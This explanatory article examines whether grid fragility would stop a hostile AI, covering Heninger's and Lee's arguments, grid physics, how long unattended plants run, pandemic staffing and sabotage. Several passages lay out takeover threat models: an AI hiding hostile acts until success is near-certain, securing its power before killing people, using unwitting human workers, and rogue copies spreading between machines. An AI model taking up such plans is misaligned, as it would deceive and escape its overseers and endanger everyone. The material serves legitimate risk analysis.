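# Would a power failure disable AI? Grid fragility and AI takeover scenarios

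## The argument that AI needs a staffed power grid

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that mostly get their electricity from the public power grid. People keep the grid running by operating power plants, repairing lines, monitoring control screens and making spare parts. Some writers on AI risk conclude that a hostile AI would be in a weak position. They argue that an AI that killed everyone would stop working when the power failed, and that people could cut the power to one that merely escaped their control. Both arguments affect estimates of how likely an AI takeover is, meaning a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. The strength of each argument depends on practical facts about power stations, repair crews, fuel tanks and robots.

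### Heninger's essay and its critics

In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (16 May 2023), Jeffrey Heninger argued that an AI that killed all humans would lose its own power supply. (TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society.) He wrote the essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI. He was responding to a sentence in *AGI Ruin* (2022) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead", all within one second.

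Heninger argues that even if people lost such a conflict, the AI would not necessarily win, because both sides can lose. AI systems need electricity from an external grid, where people run the power plants and make and install replacements for the countless parts that can break. The chips also wear out. Heninger estimates that a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computing) lasts about five to seven years, and the supply chain for new ones is among the most complicated ever built. Each step depends on only a few companies, scattered around the world. Their engineers pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship rather than manuals, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed the people who do all this work would wreck the system that keeps it running.

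Heninger allows that the AI might work out these skills for itself, but says it could not be confident in them without practical tests. An AI that killed its maintainers before testing would depend on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk but not remove it, because most people have good hands and still find a trade hard to learn. If the AI practised beforehand, he argues, people would notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to see that it is lying about its aims. The AI might instead enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned what they know, but it would need all of the relevant people, all over the world, which seems harder than winning over a small chosen group.

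The remaining objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that the takeover scenario assumes an AI with long-term goals, which it has to survive to pursue. Without such goals, it would have much less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. But some people commit murder-suicide, and he does not rule out an AI doing something similar, which he considers a real but lesser danger.

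The essay's claim weakens from an early statement that killing all humans "is suicide for the TAI" to a closing one that an AI that does so without securing its supply chain "takes a risk of destroying itself". The weaker claim is the one worth testing. The AI Impacts (2023) newsletter also used it when summarising the essay, writing that AI systems relied too heavily on human-supported infrastructure to cause extinction easily without endangering themselves.

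Most of the disagreement is about the starting conditions. Heninger assumes something like present society, in which people do nearly all the physical work. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would already have secured its independence, or would at least have foreseen the obvious mistake of acting without it. Yudkowsky describes a similar AI in a separate discussion. It hides every hostile act while it raises its chance of success from 90% to 99% to 99.9999%, and moves only when further delay would gain it almost nothing. In that scenario, the AI secures its electricity supply before anyone dies. Heninger's argument then shows that the AI has to prepare, but not that the preparation would be slow.

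People might also not recognize the preparation for a takeover. In the reply, Heninger assumes that an AI learning to maintain a grid would alarm them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) lists the electricians, utility crews and heating and cooling technicians on whom grids and data centres depend, and recommends "physical AI" as a remedy for decaying infrastructure. If companies automate this work because it is profitable, an AI could practise openly and people would have little reason to object.

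Other LessWrong readers disputed the assumption that the AI must either kill everyone or kill no one. It might keep a fraction of the population at work; one commenter expected the quickest and least resource-intensive route to self-sufficiency to involve people for generations. It might also control enough automated industry to keep running for years while it learned to make repairs. Another commenter worried about an AI too weak to think any of this through. It would seize computers, communications and power, do enormous harm, and break down later because nobody was left to maintain it. Heninger would be right about that AI, but it would already have killed people by the time it failed.

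The most useful criticism is a comment on the AI Impacts version of the essay. The commenter complained that the essay never tries to solve the problems an AI would face, and so misses obvious partial fixes. They granted that an AI would need people around for more than zero days, and thought the number of days was an interesting question.

### Lee's broader version

In the same month, the journalist Timothy B. Lee published *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Heninger argues against sudden extinction, while Lee argues more broadly against fast takeover. He finds it entirely plausible that AI systems will design better AI systems and improve very quickly. But he doubts that they could turn intelligence into control of the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, none of which a rogue AI (one acting outside the control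 of the people responsible for it) would have at the start. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible but could not build one in a garage. Building it took the Manhattan Project, with tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars, and when the bombs were ready, President Truman decided whether to use them.

In the part of the essay on electricity, Lee argues that even an AI able to wipe out humanity with a virus would still need some people to keep its data centres running. Large staffs constantly fix electricity and phone networks, though customers think of them as automatic, and if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working. Robots could not replace these workers in 2023, because few if any had the dexterity to repair an overhead power line or swap a failing server, and robots need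 repair themselves. Lee concludes that any takeover would happen gradually over several decades, with plenty of time to change course. The timing is still disputed. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra debates when AI systems will become fully autonomous.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) supports Lee's starting point. Katja Grace compares a genius in the stone age, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. On this view, most human power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, and some of that knowledge is not written down. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the designers' thinking without being able to write it down. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on the common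 stock of information. Tacit knowledge may therefore delay an AI more than stop it, and the length of that delay matters most.

A larger gap in Lee's conclusion is that the people an AI needs may not be free, or may not know whom they are working for. Readers of Understanding AI made versions of this point. One observed that it is possible to earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities one will never visit. Another thought an AI would not need loyal conspirators if it could subvert systems from which millions of people already take instructions. Lee replied that it would be hard to raise a robot army in secret, because a large factory needs a permit, the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive, and the workers will realise what they are building. That is a fair reply about weapons but a much weaker one about electricity, because an AI would not need to recruit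 line crews and plant operators, who already do the work that powers the data centres.

### Three claims about AI and electricity

Discussions of this subject tend to slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The staffing argument, made in Heninger's essay and in Lee's passage about the virus, is that AI would lose power if the people who run the grid died or stopped working. Whether this is true depends on how long the equipment can run unattended and on what could replace the staff. It does not provide a way to stop an AI while the staff are alive and working.

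The sabotage argument holds that people could disable a dangerous AI by damaging or switching off its electricity supply. It assumes that people are alive and acting deliberately, and some have proposed cutting the power as an emergency measure. The effect depends on how much of the AI's computing loses power, how long the damage lasts, and who wants to repair it. Lee mentions a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, after which utility workers restored the supply within a few hours by bypassing the affected computers. The stronger the evidence that repair crews keep a grid running, as the staffing argument claims, the less a single act of sabotage is likely to achieve while those crews are still working.

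The claim that electricity limits the growth of AI is about how many new data centres can get power, and how soon. The economist Paul Krugman, in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?*, treats a shortage of power for data centres as a danger to the wider economy. A country can lack the power plants for next year's data centres while existing ones run normally. A shortage might slow a takeover by limiting the number of chips available to an AI, but it would not interrupt the AI systems that already have power.

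### How a grid works

A grid is the connected set of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local lines that generates and delivers electricity. Transformers beside each plant raise the voltage for long-distance transmission, because carrying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current and so loses less heat in the lines. The loss rises with the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts it to a hundredth. Substations near towns and large customers lower the voltage again and contain the switches that connect or isolate each line. Because many lines meet at each substation, power can usually reach a customer by more than one route, and when one line disconnects, its share of the flow immediately shifts to the others.

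Wires do not store electricity in any useful amount, so generation has to match load, the power that customers draw at a given moment, all the time. Engineers measure load in watts, and a gigawatt is a billion of them. The sign of a mismatch is the grid frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles, normally 50 or 60 times a second (hertz). In a conventional plant this rate follows the speed of the spinning generators. When load exceeds generation, the missing energy comes out of their rotation, and they slow down. In the first moments, before anything responds, the rate of change is roughly

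f₀ × (generation − load) ÷ 2H

where f₀ is the normal frequency, generation and load are fractions of the capacity of the plants then running, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply full output. Take a 60-hertz grid with an H of 4 seconds that suddenly loses 5% of its generation. The frequency starts to fall by 60 × 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.4 hertz a second. Most grids treat a drop of one full hertz as an emergency, and this one would get there in under three seconds.

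No person can react in that time, but the grid responds automatically. Turbine governors detect the falling speed and admit more steam or water, and batteries at some sites respond even faster. If that is not enough, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid (load shedding). If that also fails, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which increases the shortfall and can lead to a cascading failure, a blackout in which each piece of equipment that disconnects overloads the next.

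Control room staff handle the slower and less predictable work. They forecast the next day's load, decide which plants should run, keep some capacity in reserve, choose when a line can safely go out of service for maintenance, and send crews to faults. Software does much of the routine minute-to-minute adjustment, and second-to-second balancing would continue for a while without staff, as long as the equipment stayed within the limits its engineers had set. The staffing argument therefore has to rest on fuel deliveries, scheduling, repairs and unforeseen trouble.

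### What a power cut does to an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training builds the model by adjusting the weights as computers process huge amounts of data, often on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a data centre can run many copies at once.

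A power cut halts both activities but does not erase the model. The weights are stored on drives that keep their contents without electricity, and an operator can keep copies in several buildings or countries. A training run that loses power can restart from its last saved state. Whether an AI runs again after a blackout therefore depends on whether any people or working machines are around to restart it. People routinely do this after storms. On an Earth with no people and no working robots, an intact copy of the weights on a drive without power would be of no use to any AI.

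### The survival test and four scenarios

The staffing argument therefore depends on whether an AI's power would last long enough without people for the AI to take over the upkeep. If a data centre's power supply would last a year without people, and the AI needed eighteen months to build and train enough robots to maintain that supply, the power would run out six months before the robots were ready. The AI could avoid this only by starting the work at least six months before the people disappeared.

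For power, the comparison concerns only the machines the AI needs, since one well-supplied site could keep running while the grid was down across most of a continent. Upkeep involves several deadlines, because fuel runs out, parts wear out and chips fail on different schedules. An AI could meet the early deadlines and miss a later one. GPU failure, after Heninger's figure of five to seven years, would be among the later deadlines, and spare chips or a lighter workload might delay it.

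*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets a higher bar than survival in this sense. It defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power sources and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. An AI that only kept one site running for a decade would survive but fall well short of self-sufficiency.

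The two lengths of time look very different from one scenario to another, and four scenarios cover most of what people have in mind.

- Sudden human extinction. Everyone dies at about the same time, and nobody is left to run the grid or to restart it. This is the scenario to which the staffing argument applies most directly. Much turns on how far the AI has prepared, and Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, reaches a conclusion close to Heninger's: AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would go down too.

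- A slow takeover with humans still working. AI systems gain control of governments, companies or armies while people go on running the plants, whether for wages, under threat or without knowing who gives the orders. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly hold robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The power then has no expiry date, and the AI can take as long as it likes over the upkeep.

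- A rogue AI spread over many sites. Copies run on computers in many places, perhaps without the owners' knowledge. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reports that researchers have built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and then runs on their chips. Most people are alive here and the grid has its staff, so the sabotage argument is the relevant one. It has to reckon with the site that keeps its power longest, because a single surviving copy can spread again.

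- States sabotaging each other's AI projects. One government damages the electricity supply of a rival's data centres to delay or deter a system it fears. The AI need not be hostile or even finished, and it does none of its own upkeep. The rival state does that, with its own engineers and money and every reason to hurry, so the attacker gains about as much time as the repairs take, less whatever work the rival can move to data centres that still have power.

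## How long a grid runs without its staff

If everyone died at the same moment, the power would stay on at first. Turbines would keep spinning, coal already inside the plants would keep burning, and automatic controls would keep matching generation to load. The blackout would come when a problem arose that the controls could not correct, and problems arise every day on a large grid. The best available estimate is that most of North America would lose power within about a day, though there are reasons to think it might now take up to three. The answer is very different if only some of the staff are missing, and the evidence for that case is better because grid operators had to plan for it in 2020.

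### The first seconds after a fault

The earlier formula for the fall in frequency follows from the energy stored in the spinning machines. At normal speed the store is H × S, where H is the number of seconds from that formula and S is the capacity of the plants then running. When a plant fails, the missing power ΔP comes out of this store. The energy of a spinning object rises with the square of its speed, so at a frequency f the store holds H × S × (f/f₀)². For a small change, it drains at 2HS/f₀ times the rate at which the frequency falls. Setting that drain equal to the missing power gives

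df/dt = −(ΔP/S) × f₀/(2H)

*Inertia Adequacy in Transient Stability Models for Synthetic Electric Grids* (2022) writes the same equation in megawatts and treats the whole grid as one machine, adding up the stored energy of every generator. Its design case is a sudden loss of 2,750 megawatts. The aim is to slow the fall in frequency enough for fast-acting equipment to respond before the first load shedding begins at 59.3 hertz.

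The 60-hertz grid in the earlier example, which loses 5% of its generation, would reach 59.3 hertz in just under two seconds if its frequency kept falling at the initial rate of 0.375 hertz a second. The equipment has to measure the fall and change its output in that time, so it has to start acting within about a second. If H were 2 seconds instead of 4, the whole fall would take less than one second. H is falling on power grids because solar panels, batteries and most new wind turbines connect through electronic converters called inverters instead of heavy spinning generators.

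According to NREL's *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a guide from a US government energy laboratory, the energy in the spinning machines can cover for a failed plant for a few seconds, which gives the governors and batteries time to respond. Because they begin to add power while the frequency is still falling, the equation gives only a rough idea of the time available, as NERC's *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and Bulk Power System Reliability Needs* (2020) points out. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability rules for large power companies.)

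None of this needs a person, but it does not cover every case. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand and disabled power plants at the same time. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump 2022) recounts that the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz before operators could disconnect enough customers. Relays in Texas do not start shedding load until 59.3 hertz, but generators may disconnect after nine minutes below 59.4. The operators brought the frequency back up in about half that time, and without them the grid might well have collapsed.

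Automatic protection can also worsen a power shortage. NERC cites a disturbance in the United Kingdom on 9 August 2019, when the frequency changed so quickly that protection systems disconnected about 350 megawatts of small generators.

### The work that automation leaves to people

A governor can raise a plant's output only if the plant has capacity to spare. US federal rules since 2018 require new plants to be able to respond to a falling frequency, but not to keep capacity in reserve. Control room staff arrange for enough plants to run below their maximum. When one plant fails and the others make up for it, that reserve is gone until somebody starts another plant. An unattended grid could therefore survive its first few failures and still collapse at a later one of the same size.

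Operators also have to stop lines from overloading. According to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), they do this by changing which lines connect to which, altering the output of some plants, cutting consumption by a few percent, or using batteries to shift the flow. The work involves a lot of manual entries and simulations, and an operator who moves to an unfamiliar grid can need months to learn it.

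The software that operators use to monitor and control the grid, known as an energy management system, fails fairly often. Utilities voluntarily reported 521 events involving these systems to NERC between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. NERC's *Preventable SCADA/EMS Events* covers 74 cases between April 2012 and January 2014, about one every nine days, in which a utility completely lost monitoring or control for more than half an hour. Such a failure does not usually cause a blackout, because plants and relays have their own local controls and staff have procedures for it. Under the reliability standard *EOP-008-2*, staff have at most two hours to bring a backup centre into full operation. *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), from an industry group called the North American Transmission Forum, covers the loss of both the main system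 and the backup. An unattended grid would have nobody to carry out these procedures.

If everyone were suddenly gone, the load would also change. Refrigerators, heating and data centres would keep drawing power, but nobody would cook dinner or start a shift at a factory. Lower demand would save fuel, but it can also make the grid harder to run, as operators found during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Chen, Bryson and colleagues (2022), in *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic*, report that light loads pushed voltages too high in the United States, Europe, Australia and Brazil. Operators responded by adjusting equipment and, in some places, taking high-voltage lines out of service. In Australia, a 25% fall in load could have made the grid harder to control.

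The closest thing to a test of a sudden change took place in India on 5 April 2020, when people turned off their lights for nine minutes at the prime minister's request, as a gesture of solidarity. Demand dropped by 32 gigawatts and then came back. The grid got through it, but operators knew the date and time in advance, as they would not with a sudden extinction. They had prepared hydro and gas plants to change output quickly and planned which lines to switch.

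### How long each kind of plant could run

The most detailed estimate of unattended running times comes from The Straight Dope, an American question-and-answer column, where a reader asked how long the electricity would last in a zombie apocalypse. SDStaff Una, a pseudonymous power plant engineer, wrote the answer, which is undated but refers to the blackout of August 2003. Una had spent many months in power plant control rooms around the world and consulted other specialists about gas pipelines and nuclear plants.

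The table lists Una's times alongside approximate shares of US generation then and in 2024. The entries for wind, solar and batteries are based on how the equipment works and do not come from Una.

| Source | Share of US generation, early 2000s | Share in 2024 | Likely running time without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 51% | 15% | Many plants stop within 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas | 17% | 43% | A day or two for combined-cycle plants, perhaps three for simpler ones |
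| Nuclear | 20% | 18% | A few days to a week |
| Hydro | 7% | 6% | Days or weeks |
| Wind | Under 1% | 10% | Usually until the surrounding grid fails |
| Large-scale solar | Almost none | 5% | Usually until the surrounding grid fails |
| Batteries | Almost none | Store power only | A few hours at full output, then they need recharging |

Coal plants stop early because somebody has to move the coal. Most plants keep it in an outdoor pile, and workers use bulldozers to push it onto a conveyor that fills silos inside the building. Full silos hold from 8 to more than 24 hours' supply at full output, but a plant may start losing power after two to four hours, depending on how full the silos are and how the coal reaches the burners. Operators also have to respond to alarms. In Una's experience, coal plants had a critical alarm that needed some response every one to three hours on average. Some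 were minor, such as a reminder to flush the ash system, while others warned of dangerously hot steam.

Gas plants are more automated but have a less reliable fuel supply. Una once worked at a plant whose simple-cycle turbines, which resemble stationary jet engines, ran for three days at a time with almost no attention. The operators turned the output down at night and up in the morning. Combined-cycle plants add a steam system that uses the turbine's waste heat, so more parts can fail. Most gas plants keep little or no fuel on site. The experts Una asked thought pipelines in most regions would hold pressure for one to three days without people, or possibly less because some pipeline equipment needs electricity. The first blackouts could therefore cut off the gas to plants that were still working.

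Nuclear plants, by contrast, have strict operating rules but plenty of fuel, and typically run for about 500 days between refuellings. Two nuclear operators told Una that a modern plant might run unattended for a few days to a week, unless something required an operator to respond. But most reactors shut down automatically if they lose their connection to the grid, because they have nowhere to send their power. A reactor that could otherwise have run for a week would therefore probably stop if the grid failed.

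Hydro plants run longest without staff because they have relatively few controls and their reservoirs often hold enough water to generate power for weeks or months. They stop when equipment fails or when conditions at the dam change and someone has to decide how to respond.

Wind turbines and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, and in good weather they could run for a long time before a fault stopped them. But most of their inverters follow the frequency of a live grid and disconnect when it fails, so a solar farm usually shuts down with the grid around it, even in full sunshine. Newer inverters can set the frequency themselves and keep a small area supplied, but they are still a minority. Most large batteries hold only a few hours of output at full power and depend on other plants to recharge them.

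### From single plants to the whole grid

A grid can fail long before most of its plants run out of fuel. Una guessed that a sudden loss of staff would cause scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, instability across much of the system within 12, and darkness in most of the United States and Canada within 24. Power would remain only in rare rural pockets near hydro plants, and perhaps at a few small wind and solar installations. Una would be surprised if more than a few abandoned sites still had power after a week.

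Una supports this with the 2003 blackout, which shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours even though people were working hard to prevent it. Part of western New York stayed powered as an island with nearly 6,000 megawatts of supply, and operators later used it to help restart the rest. Una argues that the island would not have formed without human action. This probably overstates people's role, because the final collapse took only minutes and relays made most of the separations. People mattered more afterwards, when they kept the island stable. An unattended grid might well break into islands by itself, but most of them would then have no one to balance them.

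National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) similarly predicts that plants burning fossil fuels would stop within 24 hours without a continuous fuel supply, and that falling voltages would then set off a cascading failure. The article argues for small local grids and does not explain where the 24-hour figure comes from, so it adds little independent support.

Nobody seems to have published a formal study or simulation of a large grid running for days with no staff, though engineers have modelled the loss of particular plants and lines in great detail. Una's answer is an informed guess by someone who knew coal plants well, made when coal supplied half of US electricity.

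The present mix probably allows more time. In the early 2000s about half of generation came from plants that might stop within 18 hours, and by 2024 that share had fallen to about 15%. A grid can lose 15% of its generation over several hours without collapsing if other plants have spare capacity or relays disconnect enough customers. How long the grid lasted would then depend on gas. Most gas power comes from combined-cycle plants, and pipelines hold pressure for one to three days, so the main collapse might come after one to three days.

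Heavy reliance on solar power, by contrast, shortens the time a grid can run without staff. Solar output drops every evening just as demand usually rises, and other plants have to start in time to replace it. Software can calculate which plants to start, but people confirm many of those decisions and start many of the plants. Regions that depend heavily on solar might therefore fail on the first evening. The range of one to three days is an adjustment to a guess and is no more reliable than the original.

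Una's figure of 24 hours looks least convincing for places that run almost entirely on hydro power, since Una expects hydro plants to last for days or weeks. Quebec, for example, also has its own grid, which does not share a frequency with its neighbours, so a collapse in Ohio would not bring it down in the same way. Iceland's isolated grid, which uses hydro and geothermal power, is similar. Grids like these might last a week or more, but they could still fail early. Quebec depends on very long lines from its northern dams, and in 1989 a magnetic storm blacked out the province within about 90 seconds.

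An AI that killed everyone without preparation would not have time to build machines that could take over the grid staff's work, whether the power lasted one day or three. A hydro-powered grid that ran for several weeks would give it a better chance, but still little time to learn to maintain dams, lines and substations.

### What happened to grid staffing during COVID-19

A pandemic removes only some of the staff. During COVID-19, grid operators had their first serious reason in decades to ask how many people they could do without. They worried most about control rooms, where a few specialists work close together and are hard to replace.

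Several companies isolated their operators. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that National Grid, a utility in the northeastern United States, housed 200 workers at a secret location from March 2020, most of them in recreational vehicles, and had their meals catered. After a month, a second group of 200 replaced them. Slovenia's transmission company isolated a team of six at the national control centre for two weeks while their replacements quarantined at home.

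PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the eastern United States, turned its training simulator into a third control room. Any of the three could run the whole system if the others went out of action. Chen and colleagues report that a group of PJM dispatchers lived in isolation and worked from the new room for 11 weeks in 2020, and that the company isolated its operators again from December 2020 to March 2021.

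Power plants made similar arrangements. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, collected the plants' experiences in September 2020. Plants that isolated their workers typically housed two shifts in a hotel or in trailers on the site for 14 days, while two more shifts sheltered at home, ready to replace them. One utility divided its operators and maintenance staff into five teams. Two worked 12-hour shifts for two weeks, two rested, and the fifth worked only in emergencies.

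The EPRI brief also gives examples of the absence levels that triggered isolation in earlier plans: the loss of 40% of control room operators, or of 20% of the technicians who look after a plant's instruments and controls. These are the points at which managers planned to take drastic steps to protect the remaining staff, not the points at which a plant stops working. Some utilities acted in 2020 well before absences reached such levels.

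The power stayed on. Canada had no major disruption to its grid, which Wormuth and colleagues attribute partly to extensive planning. Chen and colleagues, several of whom worked for grid operators, found no major effects on transmission or local distribution in Australia, Italy or Brazil. By April 2020, NERC had found no specific threat or damage to reliability, according to *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst* (Vasquez, 2020), an E&E News report. But NERC warned that losing enough staff could make it impossible to supply all customers safely, and that shortages could slow the response to faults and limit the help that utilities give one another.

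There were local interruptions. At one plant, a control room operator had a cough at the end of a shift, came back ten days later still coughing, and then tested positive. Two colleagues isolated themselves, and the plant shut down as a precaution while cleaners disinfected the control equipment. It still had enough people to run it, and it soon returned to service.

This is good evidence that grids can cope with a moderate shortage of staff when managers have warning and the rest of society keeps working. It is weaker evidence about severe shortages. During the pandemic, power companies considered how they would manage for nine months with 40% fewer workers and no outside help, but these accounts do not describe any grid that had to do it. The pandemic also made grids easier to run in some ways, because demand was typically about 10% lower, governments exempted critical workers from travel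 bans, and companies could postpone non-urgent work.

Postponed work eventually causes problems. In the PJM area, plant owners put off some maintenance and split other large jobs into shorter ones, but they still completed a good deal during 2020. Electrical equipment manufacturers also slowed down, and utilities in the area had few spares. Wormuth and colleagues point out that the engineers and managers whom utilities sent home as non-essential are essential in the long run, because they plan maintenance, test equipment and design replacements. A grid that kept its control rooms staffed but lost these people would run normally at first, then become less reliable over months or years.

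Bringing back former staff is difficult. Regulators suggested in 2020 that utilities could recall capable retired operators even if their certificates had expired. Jim Slevin, president of the Utility Workers Union of America, told Vasquez that this was not feasible because equipment and procedures might have changed since the retirees last worked, and people could get badly hurt or killed. Older people were also the most vulnerable to COVID-19.

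### A much deadlier pandemic

COVID-19 killed a small fraction of the people it infected. A disease that spread as easily as measles and killed a large share of those infected would keep many more workers at home because they were ill, quarantined, caring for relatives or afraid. In 2025, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues examined this danger in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

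They estimated how many highly protective respirators the United States could distribute quickly and how many its vital workers would need during the first three months. Many inputs were uncertain, so they used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input from a plausible range and records the spread of results. They also reviewed published work on vital industries and interviewed eight people, four of whom had managed operations in those industries.

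Vital workers would need an estimated 33 million respirators, with a 90% range of 16 to 65 million. Official stockpiles, military and hospital supplies, shop and factory inventories and equipment already in private workplaces add up to only about 7.1 million, with a range of 4.2 to 12 million.

To estimate the smallest plausible vital workforce, Mulhall and colleagues kept half of essential energy workers, about 660,000 people, on the grounds that businesses would need much less power. They assumed this figure for a calculation about respirators and did not test whether a grid could run with half its staff. The figure also includes people who produce and transport fuel, as well as those who run power plants and lines. Even so, a 50% cut is not far from the 40% loss of staff that utilities were planning for in 2020.

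By their estimates, a respirator shortage also would not necessarily bring down the grid. If 660,000 is half of essential energy workers, there are about 1.3 million in total. Giving each of them two respirators would take 2.6 million, below even the low end of the estimated supply. Governments would have to give energy workers high priority and quickly find the respirators, most of which are in private workplaces rather than stockpiles. That would be difficult in an emergency, but a much smaller task than protecting everybody.

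The paper's most serious warning is that an energy company without good plans could run out of control room staff within a few weeks, because the whole shift has to quarantine if one operator becomes infected. The isolation schemes of 2020 addressed this problem, and companies would presumably use them again. Managers can also relax the quarantine rule. As a last resort, the industry's 2020 guidelines allowed infected control centre operators to keep working together in a single room. This might keep a grid going through an illness that most people can work through, but it would not help much if the illness quickly left operators unable to stand.

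Mulhall and colleagues also describe how failures could reinforce one another. People who lose water and electricity find it harder to stay at home and keep clean, so more of them become infected and fewer are left to restore the supply. They call their work an initial analysis and note that it leaves out much of the extraction and refining of fuel. Those omissions matter where the power supply depends on fuel deliveries.

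### Gradual loss and prepared loss

Una also considered a version in which staff disappear slowly, so the survivors can decide what to give up. Operators would cut off whole districts to reduce the load, divide the grid into islands so that one plant's failure did not bring down the others, and disable non-critical alarms that might otherwise shut a plant down. They would also ignore many safety and pollution rules. With these measures, fuel rather than control problems would limit how long the grid could run.

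Coal plants held about 45 to 60 days' supply on average when Una was writing. Running them at lower output could stretch this to six months or more, which implies an average of a quarter to a third of full power. After that, all but a few plants next to mines would need deliveries, which depend on a long chain of workers. According to Wormuth and colleagues, mines in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming produced about 40% of US coal in 2018, and trains carried some of it as far as Georgia. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, shipments of anthracite coal to New York City reportedly fell by about 17%.

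Nuclear plants could last longer. Una thought they might run for a year or more before needing fuel. The average would be somewhat shorter, because reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months and would typically be about halfway through that period. Refuelling takes hundreds of specialists working close together, which would be hard to arrange in a collapsing society. Gas plants might be the most vulnerable, since they have little storage and need people to maintain the wells and balance the pipelines. Hydro plants could run until an essential part wore out.

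A gradual loss could therefore leave a reduced supply running for months, and in some places for years. This would suit a hostile AI much better than a sudden extinction, because people trying to save themselves would also keep its data centres supplied unless they chose to disconnect them. Measures that protect hospitals and water pumps, such as islands around reliable plants, would also protect any computers inside them.

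An AI that expected to lose its human staff could make such arrangements beforehand. An unattended grid stops in its first day or two partly because nobody is forecasting, scheduling plants, watching for overloads and switching lines. Slovenia's isolated team shows how few people this work can take at the national level, although thousands of others were still working in the country's plants and on its lines. A capable AI with access to the control systems could probably do much of it, because it consists of handling information and making decisions. The AI could also disconnect nearly all the customers, since there would be nobody left to serve, and power only the machines it needed. The grid would then need much less fuel and far fewer working plants.

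How long a grid ran without staff would depend heavily on its types of power plant. Controlling the software would not move coal from the pile to the conveyor or repair a gas compressor. Hydro plants, and solar or wind farms with batteries and suitable inverters, avoid most of these problems. National Geographic suggests that a local grid of renewable sources with automatic controls could run for days, weeks or possibly even years without people, using technology that was already on sale in 2013. The article cites no trial of such a system. Without anyone to replace failed inverters, pumps or switches, the supply would shrink as parts broke, so how long it lasted would depend on how much spare equipment was already connected and on whether robots could do the repairs.

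## What sabotage has done to grids and how long repair takes

Sabotage leaves repair crews alive and at work, so the length of an outage depends on how quickly people can reroute power, restart plants and replace damaged equipment. Individuals and small groups have attacked grids many times. In Europe and the United States, these attacks have caused either no outage or a local one lasting hours or days. Wars have caused much larger losses, as has at least one attack on a weak national grid.

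### Why one loss rarely causes a blackout

Grid operators in Europe and North America follow a rule called N−1. If a grid has N major elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, it has to stay within safe limits after losing any one of them. The rule restricts how much power the equipment may carry on an ordinary day. Suppose n identical lines run side by side and each can carry C megawatts. Together they could carry nC, but if one disconnected, the others would have to take over its share, so the safe total is

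(n − 1) × C

Two 1,000-megawatt lines may therefore carry only 1,000 megawatts between them. Five such lines may carry 4,000 megawatts, each at 80% of its limit. Power divides less evenly on a real grid, so control room software repeats the calculation every few minutes for a long list of possible failures.

As with reserve capacity, the first failure uses up the margin, and operators can take about half an hour to restore it. The protection can fail if a second element disconnects before they finish, or if one event disconnects several elements together, as severe storms do. It can also fail if operators are wrong about the state of the grid. In the North American blackout of August 2003, a software fault left control room staff unaware that lines were disconnecting.

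Martin Braun, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Energy Economics and Energy System Technology, gives a similar account in The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026). He says that whether the German grid would collapse depends on which elements fail, whether they fail together, and how the grid is running at that moment, so no particular number of megawatts or substations marks the point of collapse.

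### Germany in September 2026

On the evening of 1 September 2026, a suspected attack near Rommerskirchen in the Rhineland shut down five coal-fired units with a combined capacity of 4.2 gigawatts. The grid operator Amprion said customers kept their power (The Insider, *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case*, 2026). RWE, which owns the units, expected 2.6 gigawatts back the next day and the other 1.6 by the weekend.

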